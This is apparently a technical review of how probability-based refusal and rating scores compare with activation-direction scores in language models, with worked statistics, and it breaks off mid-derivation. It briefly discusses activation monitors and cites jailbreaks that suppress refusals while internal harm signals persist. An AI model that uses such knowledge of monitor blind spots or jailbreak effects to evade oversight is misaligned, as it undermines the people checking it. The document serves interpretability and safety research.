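# Agreement between output probabilities and activation directions as measures of behaviour in language models

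## The two measures and how each is computed

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. A chat assistant runs the model in a loop, each time picking a piece and adding it to the text, until the answer is complete. Researchers often want to know how strongly a model leans, at a given moment, towards behaviours such as refusing a request, flattering the user, preferring one task to another or reporting a good mood. One measure is the probability the model gives to the words that would express the behaviour. The other uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the computation produces. Certain fixed directions in the space of these lists are associated with particular behaviours, and the second score is how far the activations extend along the relevant direction. Whether the two scores rise and fall together,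 and what it would show if they did, depends partly on which of the several versions of each score a study uses.

### From text to probabilities

Tokens are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025). Many of the relevant experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. It has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and it keeps 4,096 numbers for each token of the text at each layer, according to *VASAE* (2026).

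Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps. The model first looks up each token in a table, which supplies a starting list of numbers. The list then passes through the layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's list by itself. Both blocks add their result to the list and leave what was there in place, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses as

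h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

with h(ℓ) for the list after layer ℓ. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer has written stays there until another actively deletes it. That persistence is one reason to expect that a direction can remain readable over many layers.

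After the last layer the model rescales the list to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score, or logit, per token. For a token t with row u(t), and with n for the rescaled list,

z(t) = u(t) · n

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

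p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

with the sum running over every token s in the vocabulary. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves every probability as it was, so only differences between logits matter, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out.

### Behavioural states, and why one measure may not do

A behavioural state is a model's tendency at a given point in a text, such as being about to refuse or about to agree with the user. It depends on both the model and the text, so the same model can be in a refusing state after one prompt and not after the next. The term does not imply that the model has or lacks feelings.

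An output measure takes little compute and stays close to what people care about, which is what the model will write. But it is informative only where the next token could express the behaviour. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without the answer options. With the options present, the most probable next token was almost always one of the letters A to D, even for questions that the model mostly refused without them. A first-token measure therefore shows almost no refusal on the multiple-choice version, regardless of what the model would do with the same question in conversation.

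Outputs can also mislead. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreaks stopped models from refusing, but the activations could still represent the request as harmful.

A monitor that reads activations might in principle raise an alarm when the output is uninformative. Researchers would first have to show that the geometric score measures the state in question, and the obvious way is to compare it with the output in cases where the output is informative. The weakness of this plan is that agreement in those cases may not mean the score also works where the output is uninformative.

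### Output measures

The simplest one applies to a question that the model has to answer with one of two tokens, such as Yes and No. The log-odds are

log p(Yes) − log p(No) = z(Yes) − z(No)

because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. If Yes has probability 0.6 and No has 0.2, the log-odds are log 3, or 1.10. (At the last layer this quantity is itself a projection of the activations, which makes a certain amount of agreement a matter of arithmetic.)

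A word usually corresponds to several tokens, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the same two words with a leading space. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how models answer moral questions, Shi (2026) adds up the probabilities of two opposing sets of tokens. One set contains "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", and the other contains their four opposites. The measure is the logarithm of the first set's total probability minus the logarithm of the second's. Shi prefers logarithms because the model's answers were close to all-or-nothing, with the probability of "Acceptable" below 0.1 in 59 percent of the examples. At such low values, a small change in probability can be a large change in the odds. For example, a rise from 0.001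 to 0.01 increases the odds about tenfold.

For refusal the usual measure compares a set of opening tokens with everything else. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, write it as

refusal score = log Σ p(t), over t in R, − log Σ p(t), over t not in R

where R holds the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I" in English. The two groups together make up the whole vocabulary. If P is the total probability of the openers, the score is therefore log(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when P is one half, 2.2 when P is 0.9 and −4.6 when P is 0.01. Wang and colleagues worked in 14 languages and chose R separately for each. They ran the model on harmful and harmless prompts and kept the most frequent first tokens that set the answers to harmful prompts apart.

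The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which uses it as a substitute for judging complete answers because it takes less compute. That paper calls the log-odds a "refusal metric" and reserves "refusal score" for a search for stock phrases in the finished answer, so "refusal score" refers to different output measures in two closely related papers.

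Where the model has to give a rating, Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, use the expected digit:

r = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

after rescaling the ten probabilities so that they sum to one. In their worked example the model's written answer is 5 and its expected rating is 5.29, since the digits above 5 outweigh those below. The rescaling does little harm as long as the digits hold nearly all the probability. In this experiment they held 99.9 percent on average, and 72 percent in the worst case.

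### Samples, judges and the rest of the answer

All of these numbers come from one run of the model and involve no random sampling. Many studies instead have the model write several answers and count how many show the behaviour. Epifantsev and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each open question ten times and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B eight times, with up to 256 tokens per answer. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". A frequency based on ten answers can change only in steps of 0.1, and if the true rate is one half, its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. This noise pulls any correlation with the frequency towards zero.

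Temperature adds a systematic difference that taking more samples cannot remove. This experiment samples at temperature 0.7, which divides every logit by 0.7 before the softmax and so multiplies the log-odds between any two tokens by about 1.43. In a choice between two tokens, a probability of 73 percent becomes about 81 percent.

Other studies have a person or a second model judge the finished answer. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both human raters and the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers from models that take images as well as text. For the three existing methods tested on biology questions, the refusal rates from the two kinds of judge differed by at most three percentage points (31 against 34 percent). So a judge model can identify refusals fairly well, but it makes its own errors and still measures only the answers the tested model happened to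 write.

Unlike a judge, a first-token measure doesn't take into account anything after the first token. This matters even for refusals, which tend to follow a formula. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct opened with "I'm sorry, but I". The first token is "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. "Sorry" is the third token, and the word that expresses the refusal ("cannot", "can't" or "don't") comes around the seventh.

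A longer opening helps somewhat. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) takes the log probability of the three-token phrase "I can't", adding the versions with a straight and a curly apostrophe, and compares it with labels for complete answers to 11,000 prompts. The phrase accounts for about 88 percent of the refusals, but a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one only about 76 percent of the time. The labels also cover refusals that redirect the user or decline only part of a request, and these can open like an ordinary helpful reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a refusal opener as "a propensity, not a guarantee", so it reports a strict judge's label next to the first-token rate.

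The mismatch also occurs outside refusal. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions are a very poor guide to the written answers of instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests), and warned especially about sensitive topics. *Look at the Text* (2024) reached a similar conclusion, although the first token and the text matched in one of its models, Mistral. A very high first-token probability may also carry little information about the rest of the response. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave a single opening token a probability of 0.995 on grade-school mathematics problems, yet its answers were right almost as often when the experimenters forced it to start with less likely tokens. The version without instruction tuning spread its probability more widely,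 and its accuracy fell from 70 percent with the most likely opening token to 55 percent with the twentieth most likely.

First-token measures are reliable when the prompt forces the behaviour into one token, as with a yes-or-no question or a digit, but they are nearly useless for behaviour that appears later, such as flattery in the third paragraph of a response.

### Geometric measures

To get a direction, researchers most often subtract averages. They collect two groups of texts, record the activations at one layer and one token of each text, and compute

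v = mean activation of group 1 − mean activation of group 2

Dividing v by its own length gives a direction of length one, v̂.

The meaning of the direction depends on which groups are compared. Wang and colleagues compare harmful with harmless prompts, a difference in the input. Epifantsev and colleagues compare prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, a difference in the model's response. Yang and colleagues studied models that almost never refused, so they appended "Sorry," to the question and compared the activations with those for the question alone. All three call the result a refusal vector or direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance and finds that their directions are geometrically distinct.

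Before averaging the activations, Wang and colleagues discard harmful prompts with a negative refusal score. This is a sensible way to make sure the activations relate to refusal, but it means that the geometric measure depends partly on the output measure.

The other common source of a direction is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the activations. Shi trains a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b gives the log-odds of one class against the other. Shi fits it on activations with every coordinate scaled to unit spread, converts the weights back to the original units, drops b and scales the weights to length one. Martorell and Bianchi use an intermediate method. They subtract averages and then divide each coordinate by its variance within the groups, because Google's Gemma 3 models concentrate much of their variance in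 a single coordinate that would otherwise dominate the direction.

With a direction in hand, the score for a new text is usually the projection, h · v̂. Some studies use the cosine, which also divides by the length of h:

projection = h · v̂  cosine = h · v̂ / |h|

The projection and the cosine can rank texts differently. A text with projection 2 and an activation of length 10 has a cosine of 0.20, while a text with projection 3 and length 20 has a cosine of only 0.15. Across the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examines, the average length of the residual stream grows by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama, so raw projections from different layers are not comparable. Cosines at least share a scale from −1 to 1, but a cosine can fall merely because the rest of the activation grew.

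Cosines in this field look small. Epifantsev and colleagues report about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for clearly harmful ones. For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Real activations are far from random, though, and share much structure unrelated to the behaviour.

Then comes the reading position. Shi chooses the layer by the Fisher ratio,

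J = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the projections in each class, computed on texts that the probe did not train on. In Qwen2.5-7B this ratio peaks at 5.58 in layer 10 of 28 and is below 1 by layer 15. Martorell and Bianchi likewise take the layer that best separates 40 held-out texts. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* stops short of the final layers on purpose, since its author or authors expect the activation there to line up mostly with the unembedding row of the answer token. A reading that late would amount to a second look at the output.

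The direction also depends on which token the activations are read from. Chat software wraps the user's words in fixed marker tokens, and *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues drew a harmfulness direction from the instruction itself and a separate refusal direction from the token after it. Epifantsev and colleagues read Llama at the fifth token from the end of the prompt and Qwen at the last, so their figures for the two models come from different token positions. A model with 32 layers and five candidate tokens has 160 combinations of layer and token to try. Choosing the best combination on the same prompts used to compute the final correlation will make that correlation too high.

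### Putting a number on agreement

Five invented prompts, with invented scores, are enough to show how the statistics work.

| Prompt | P (refusal openers) | Refusal score | Projection | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how yeast makes dough rise | 0.01 | −4.60 | 1 | helps |
| Explain how a door lock works | 0.05 | −2.94 | 2 | helps |
| Explain how to pick a door lock | 0.40 | −0.41 | 5 | helps |
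| Write a threatening letter to a neighbour | 0.90 | 2.20 | 4 | refuses |
| Explain how to build a bomb | 0.98 | 3.89 | 8 | refuses |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)² )

The mean projection x̄ is 4 and the mean refusal score ȳ is −0.37. The products of the deviations sum to 34.8, and the squared deviations sum to 30 for the projections and 49.2 for the refusal scores, so r = 34.8 / √(30 × 49.2) = 0.91. The variance explained is r² = 0.82, which is the share of the variance in the refusal scores that a straight-line fit on the projections accounts for. Using the raw probabilities P instead of the refusal scores would give r = 0.84. With only five prompts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around 0.91 runs from 0.12 to 0.99.

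Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it ignores the shape of the curve. Here it is 0.90, because only the third and fourth prompts are out of order. When one measure is a yes-or-no label, such as a judge's verdict, the usual statistic is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Pairing each refused prompt in the table with each answered one gives six pairs. The projection orders five of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

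Mutual information is the most general of these statistics. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one score reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is zero only if the two measures are independent, so it can detect a U-shaped relation that Pearson and Spearman correlations would miss. It doesn't show whether the relation is positive or negative, and estimating it takes far more data than estimating either correlation. If the two measures are jointly normal with Pearson correlation r, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), or about 1.3 bits at r = 0.91.

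None of these requires the two measures to use the same unit, because doubling every projection or adding ten to it leaves all of them unchanged. The two measures can agree in this sense and still disagree in practice. For example, an alarm set at a projection of 4.5 would flag the lock-picking prompt, which the model answered, but not the threatening letter, which it refused.

The choice of output measure alone can change the result. Martorell and Bianchi compared the same 32,000 ratings with their internal directions in three ways. For wellbeing, the Spearman correlation was 0.44 with the expected digit, 0.35 with the most probable digit and 0.31 with a sampled digit. Shi, by contrast, reports r = 0.90 between a projection and the type of moral question, a label that belongs to the prompt. This correlation shows how well the direction separates two kinds of input, but not whether it follows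 the model's answer.

### Levels at which the measures can agree

Much of the correlation in the table comes from the gap between harmless and sensitive prompts. Among the last three prompts alone, r drops to 0.63. A study that mixes plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests can therefore find a high correlation between prompts even though the geometric measure gives little information about borderline cases, where a monitor would be most useful.

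The two measures can be related differently across condition averages than across individual conversations. Over ten turns of conversation, Martorell and Bianchi found that the models' average happiness rating rose while the average score along the wellbeing direction fell. Within any given turn, however, conversations with higher scores had slightly higher ratings. A single correlation pooled over all turns would mix this weak positive relation with the negative one across turns.

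Comparisons between models are the hardest to make. Every model has its own vocabulary, direction and activation lengths, so a raw projection of 5 in one model is not comparable to a 5 in another. Standardising scores within each model puts them on a common scale, but it also removes the differences between models that the comparison was meant to measure. That leaves unit-free quantities such as cosines, usually compared across a handful of models.

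Matched pairs give the cleanest comparison. The experimenter changes one thing about a prompt and checks whether the two measures change together, which keeps differences in topic from affecting the result. The WMDP questions form such pairs when asked in both open and multiple-choice form. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in more than half of its open answers, the cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple choice, close to the level for harmless prompts. Refusals also fell, from frequent to almost none, so a monitor on this direction would have shown little more sign of refusal than the output did.

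Two things weaken the comparison. The output measure changed along with the format, from phrases in sampled answers to the single most probable token. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines were also near zero in both formats, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat that model's result as suggestive. The Llama data show slightly more than that both measures fell on average. In open form, the cosine rose from the questions Llama never refused to those it refused most, whereas in multiple choice all groups were near the harmless level. The cosine therefore fell most in the groups where refusals fell most.

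## What the model's arithmetic guarantees about their agreement

At the last layer the two measures can be one and the same number. With the softmax denominator cancelled, the log-odds of two tokens A and B are the difference between the dot products of their unembedding rows with n, the rescaled output of the final layer:

log(p(A) / p(B)) = u(A)·n − u(B)·n = (u(A) − u(B)) · n

The vector u is the difference u(A) − u(B). The output measure, the log-odds of A over B, is u·n, which equals the projection of n on the direction of u multiplied by the length of u. A value of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of A, since exp(2.2) is 9.03. The length of u is the same for every text, so the log-odds and the projection have a correlation of exactly 1 on any collection of texts, and measuring that correlation only tests whether the code works.

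The identity concerns only the ratio of the two probabilities. Log-odds of 2.2 fit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but also 0.009 and 0.001, where a third token could have probability 0.99. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a study of yes-or-no verification, therefore states the result for forced choice, where the decoder must pick one of the two answer tokens and the sign of u·n determines which. In free generation, the model may produce a different token.

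Many studies project the activations before the final rescaling, and this changes the result slightly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a common form of the rescaling as n = Γh / r(h), where Γ multiplies each entry of h by a learned constant and r(h) is the root mean square of the entries. For a list of D numbers, r(h) equals |h| / √D, and so

log-odds = (Γu)·h / r(h) = √D × |Γu| × cosine(h, Γu)

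Before the rescaling, therefore, the cosine with Γu matches the log-odds exactly. The raw projection on Γu has the correct sign, but its magnitude is too large for texts whose activation vectors are long. In practice the difference may be small. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts one text's activations from those of a matched text and multiplies the result by the unembedding, with and without the final normalisation. The two versions had a mean cosine of about 0.95 and the same top five tokens, but the order of tokens far down the list differed.

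A difference of unembedding rows can also serve as a geometric measure a few layers before the end. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied how Gemma 2-2B-it formats JSON, a notation for structured data. The model always wrapped its JSON in a code fence by default, and never did when explicitly told not to. The researchers subtracted the row for the fence marker from the row for an opening brace. Projections on this direction separated the two kinds of output, and adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the fence on every test query. None of 100 random directions had this effect. This is the most favourable case for agreement, because the behaviour is a choice between two known tokens and the measurement comes from just before the output.

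### Where the identity stops holding exactly

A set of tokens is still compatible with a single direction as long as the measure adds up logits. As *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows, any weighted sum of logits is the projection on the same weighted sum of unembedding rows. The mean logit of four refusal openers minus the mean logit of four helpful openers would therefore satisfy the identity. The usual measures add up probabilities instead. For two sets R and S,

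log( Σ p(t) over R / Σ p(t) over S ) = log Σ exp(z(t)) over R − log Σ exp(z(t)) over S

and the right-hand side is a curved function of n. Its slope is a weighted average of the rows in R minus a weighted average of the rows in S, where each token's weight is its share of its own set's probability. If "I" holds nearly all the refusal probability in one text and "Sorry" holds it in another, the relevant direction is close to the row for "I" in one case and the row for "Sorry" in the other. No fixed direction fits both.

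This error can be larger when the sets are larger. The logarithm of a sum of k exponentials exceeds the largest exponent by at most log k. For Shi's two sets of four tokens, the measure is within log 4, or 1.39, of the difference between the highest logits in each set. For the refusal score, whose second set is nearly the whole vocabulary, the limit in Llama-3.1-8B is about 11.8, which is too loose to be useful. An expected rating is also not linear in the logits, because it weights each digit by its probability.

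The denominators no longer cancel in longer answers. An answer's log probability is a sum with one term per token, and each term has its own n and its own denominator. If the two answers are "I can't help" and "Sure, here is", the model's input differs after the first token, so the later denominators differ and remain in the result. The identity applies even less to sampled choices and judges' scores, since no unembedding row corresponds to a judge's verdict.

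### The slope at an earlier layer

Researchers mostly read behavioural directions from the middle of the network, where many attention and feed-forward blocks still lie between the activation and the output. The last-layer identity gives no guarantee there, but calculus gives a local one. Hold the rest of the text's computation fixed and treat the log-odds as a function M(h) of the activation h at the reading position. For a small step of size ε along a direction d,

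M(h + εd) ≈ M(h) + ε × ∇M(h)·d

where the gradient ∇M(h) lists how fast the log-odds change with each entry of h. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) uses the product ∇M(h)·d as the output's local sensitivity to a direction. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

∇M(h)·d = u · J(h)d

J(h) is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each entry of n changes as each entry of h changes. Multiplying the step by J(h) approximates the change it causes in n through the later layers, and u converts that into a change in log-odds.

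A direction at right angles to u can still influence the output from an earlier layer. Suppose the activations have two entries, with u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). At the last layer, u·d is 0, so a step along d doesn't change the log-odds. But if we take a unit step along d at an earlier layer, and a later layer adds half of the second entry to the first, the step becomes (0.5, 1) and the slope is 0.5. A step of 0.2 then raises the log-odds by 0.1 and the odds by about 11 percent.

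The approximation has two weaknesses. J(h) depends on h, so the slope differs from text to text and even along a single large step. The activation at one token is also only part of the model's state, because later attention blocks bring in information from other tokens. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* makes the second point and reports that one of its own mid-layer approximations failed.

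Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use the slope to explain why some directions act on the output and others do not. Their output measure is P, the total probability of a set of tokens that express a concept. For a step v, the first-order change is

ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here J maps the step v to changes in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how much the step changes the logits of likely tokens. Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), which is highest when P is one half. Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is positive if the step favours the concept's tokens over the others and negative if it favours the others.

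Responsiveness matters less if the output measure is log-odds. If a step along a direction raises the logit of every refusal opener by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the log-odds refusal score rises by 1 whatever its starting value. The probability P, however, rises from 0.50 to 0.73 in one text and from 0.01 to 0.027 in another. In the second text, the direction could therefore seem almost ineffective when measured by P but fully effective when measured by log-odds.

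Shafran and Geva tested the account on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 concepts and 16,000 web texts. They added each concept's difference in means to the activations and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each factor. The rise in P was 84 percent smaller when capacity was low and 95 percent smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, P could fall. The output responded mainly to a small number of directions in activation space. The median effective number was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1 percent of the number of dimensions.

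The results on context are more worrying for a fixed behavioural direction. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would best promote a concept in one text and tried it in another. Its alignment was less than a tenth of that of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40 percent in later layers. Alignment also depends on position within the text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a direction for green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the final token. The first-order effect was 3.2 times larger at "green", even though the final token had more than three times the capacity. These experiments used neutral texts, where the concept often had little reason to come up. The slope for refusal might be steadier at the token just before a chat model's answer, but the arithmetic does not guarantee this.

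Directions that detect a concept can lie at least partly within the part of the space that affects the output. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, and the median steering score improved by between 17 and 118 percent depending on the model. Much of the information was evidently available both inside and outside those directions, and ordinary probe training does not favour the ones that affect the output.

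### Averaging the slope over many texts

A slope that changes with every text is inconvenient as a measure, so several methods replace it with a single matrix for each layer. The logit lens multiplies the activation from a middle layer directly by the unembedding. *U-Space* (2026) explains that this amounts to setting J to the identity matrix, as if the later layers passed the activation on unchanged. The approximation is reasonable near the end of the network but poor near the start.

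The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average Jacobian instead. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute

J̄(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

over 1,000 texts, all positions t, and the same or later positions t′. They multiply an activation by J̄(ℓ), normalise the result and apply the unembedding, which produces a ranked list of tokens. Each token thereby gets its own direction at layer ℓ, its row of the unembedding multiplied by J̄(ℓ). Up to the final normalisation, subtracting the directions for Yes and No gives a mid-layer counterpart of u.

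The resulting projection estimates what an activation tends to make the model write across many contexts, now or later in the text. It can differ from the next-token log-odds in a particular text. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens ranking of ten candidates typically had a high Spearman correlation with their ranking by next-token logits, and the correlation increased towards later layers. On other prompts, the lens showed words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the model was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first at several layers.

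In an experiment that bears directly on difference-in-means directions, they recorded the activation before the answer to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. When they swapped one concept for another along this part in the naming task, the new concept entered the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder at the same magnitude. Most of such a vector can therefore have almost no effect on what the model reports and still contribute to any projection onto the vector.

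The J-lens can also show which words a behavioural direction favours. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a direction in each of 31 languages that separates Qwen3-32B's default assistant persona from role-play. When they decomposed these directions into J-lens directions, the first word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages. These words fit the idea of an assistant, but an assistant would not usually begin an answer with them, so a first-token measure could easily miss variation along these directions.

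The lens also covers only single tokens, and its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that the lens's readings neither measure the next-token distribution directly nor show that the model uses the information in them. An alternative, the tuned lens, is trained to reproduce the model's output distribution from each layer, so its agreement with the output can't count as a discovery.

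### What the linear representation hypothesis adds

The last-layer identity supplies a separate direction for every pair of tokens. A behaviour such as refusal involves many pairs, and nothing in the softmax makes their directions similar. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as single directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give it a precise form. They consider pairs of words that differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen" or "roi" and "reine". The concept has a linear representation if the differences between the unembedding rows of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector g. Substituting this into the identity gives, for every pair,

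log-odds of the pair = α × g·n

with a positive number α that may vary between pairs. A single projection then tracks the log-odds of all the pairs at once, which is what a geometric measure of a behaviour needs.

Park and colleagues assume that a concept's value can be read from the word itself, as male can be read from "king". This is hard to meet for behavioural states. The token "I", for example, does not reveal refusal, because it also opens helpful answers. They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, mostly grammatical forms and translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the vector differences between paired words were much better aligned than those between random word pairs, although not perfectly. The theory applies to the final representation, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where most behavioural directions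 come from, to future work.

Park and colleagues also distinguish the direction that measures a concept, g, from the direction that changes it. To change the concept alone, one adds a vector that raises g·n without changing the log-odds for any concept that can vary independently. Under further assumptions, this vector is C⁻¹g, where C is the covariance of the unembedding rows across the vocabulary. The theory leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues chose to set them all to one to get this formula. In their tests, adding the male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

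An ordinary cosine between two directions can mislead. Multiplying one entry of every final activation by ten and dividing the same entry of every unembedding row by ten leaves all the logits the same. Training on next-token prediction therefore doesn't favour either version, but the angles between directions differ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as equivalent.

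*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to expect linear structure. It models text as generated by hidden concepts and proves that, under three conditions, the final representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of these concepts given the text. The unembedding rows must be varied enough, the text must almost completely determine the concepts, and the concepts' probabilities must differ little from one next token to another. Borderline prompts may fail the second condition because their text can leave the concept uncertain. Even when the theorem applies, each direction can mix several concepts, and separating them is hard and has no unique solution without further assumptions.

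### How two directions at right angles can correlate

Suppose a researcher has a direction d from some source and compares the projection d·h with u·h across texts. Let μ be the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between entries i and j of the activations. The covariance of the two scores is the average of u·(h − μ) times d·(h − μ), which equals uᵀΣd. Setting d equal to u gives the variance uᵀΣu, and likewise for d. Their Pearson correlation is therefore

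corr(u·h, d·h) = uᵀΣd / √( uᵀΣu × dᵀΣd )

At the last layer, with n in place of h, this is the correlation between the log-odds and the geometric measure. It would equal the cosine between u and d if every entry of the activations had the same variance and no two entries were correlated. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. It used this formula to compare truthfulness probes and to predict how well a probe from one domain would work in another. The formula accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the results, compared with 56 percent for the plain cosine.

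In an extreme case the correlation is high and the cosine is zero. Let u and d have length one and be orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so that u·d = 0. Let the activations contain a shared factor with variance 100, whose direction has a component of 0.2 along u and 0.2 along d. This factor might be as simple as the difference between harmless and harmful prompts. Add independent noise with variance 1 in every direction. Then

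variance of each score = 0.2² × 100 + 1 = 5

covariance = 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4

correlation = 4/5 = 0.8

A step of any size along d at the last layer, after the rescaling, raises the projection on d by the size of the step but doesn't change u·n, because u·d = 0. (A step before the rescaling could pull the log-odds slightly towards zero by lengthening the activation.) The correlation would be 0.5 with a factor variance of 25 and 0.94 with a variance of 400, but the step would have no effect on u·n in either case.

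The scores can also be uncorrelated even though a step along d changes the log-odds. Suppose u·d is 0.5, so that a unit step along d raises the log-odds by 0.5. Suppose also that a factor with variance 25 has components of 0.2 along u and −0.1 along d. The noise contributes 0.5 to the covariance and the factor contributes −0.5, so the covariance is zero.

For earlier layers a standard result, Stein's lemma, separates the two questions neatly. If the activations are Gaussian, meaning jointly normal, and the log-odds depend on the text only through h, then

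covariance of log-odds and d·h = gᵀΣd  average effect of a small step = g·d

where g is now the average gradient of the log-odds over the texts. Correlation thus depends on the output's slope along Σd, while the effect of a step depends on its slope along d. The two can have opposite signs if some factor with a large variance pulls Σd away from d.

Galeone and colleagues found a similar real case in the same Gemma model. They asked it 100 questions, 50 about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. They computed one direction as a difference in means and another from the unembedding rows for cautious and confident openers. Each direction separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, so the two scores must have been clearly correlated across the questions, although the cosine between the directions was only 0.11. The difference in means had a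 cosine of −0.06 with a direction built from refusal tokens. Adding the difference in means to the activations made refusals less frequent.

### Directions made from the model's own outputs

The covariance formula has an uncomfortable consequence for studies that sort texts by what the model does. Suppose a researcher computes the log-odds s = u·n for many texts, splits the texts at some threshold, and subtracts the mean activation of the low group from that of the high group. If the activations are Gaussian, the average activation among texts with a given value of s lies on a straight line:

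mean of n given s = μ + Σu × (s − u·μ) / uᵀΣu

This is ordinary linear regression of each entry of n on s. Averaging it within each group and subtracting gives

v = Σu × (mean s of high group − mean s of low group) / uᵀΣu

The fraction is positive, so v points along Σu. The covariance between the log-odds and the projection on v is then a positive multiple of uᵀΣΣu, the squared length of Σu. It is zero if the log-odds do not vary. Otherwise it is positive, so the arithmetic alone guarantees a positive correlation.

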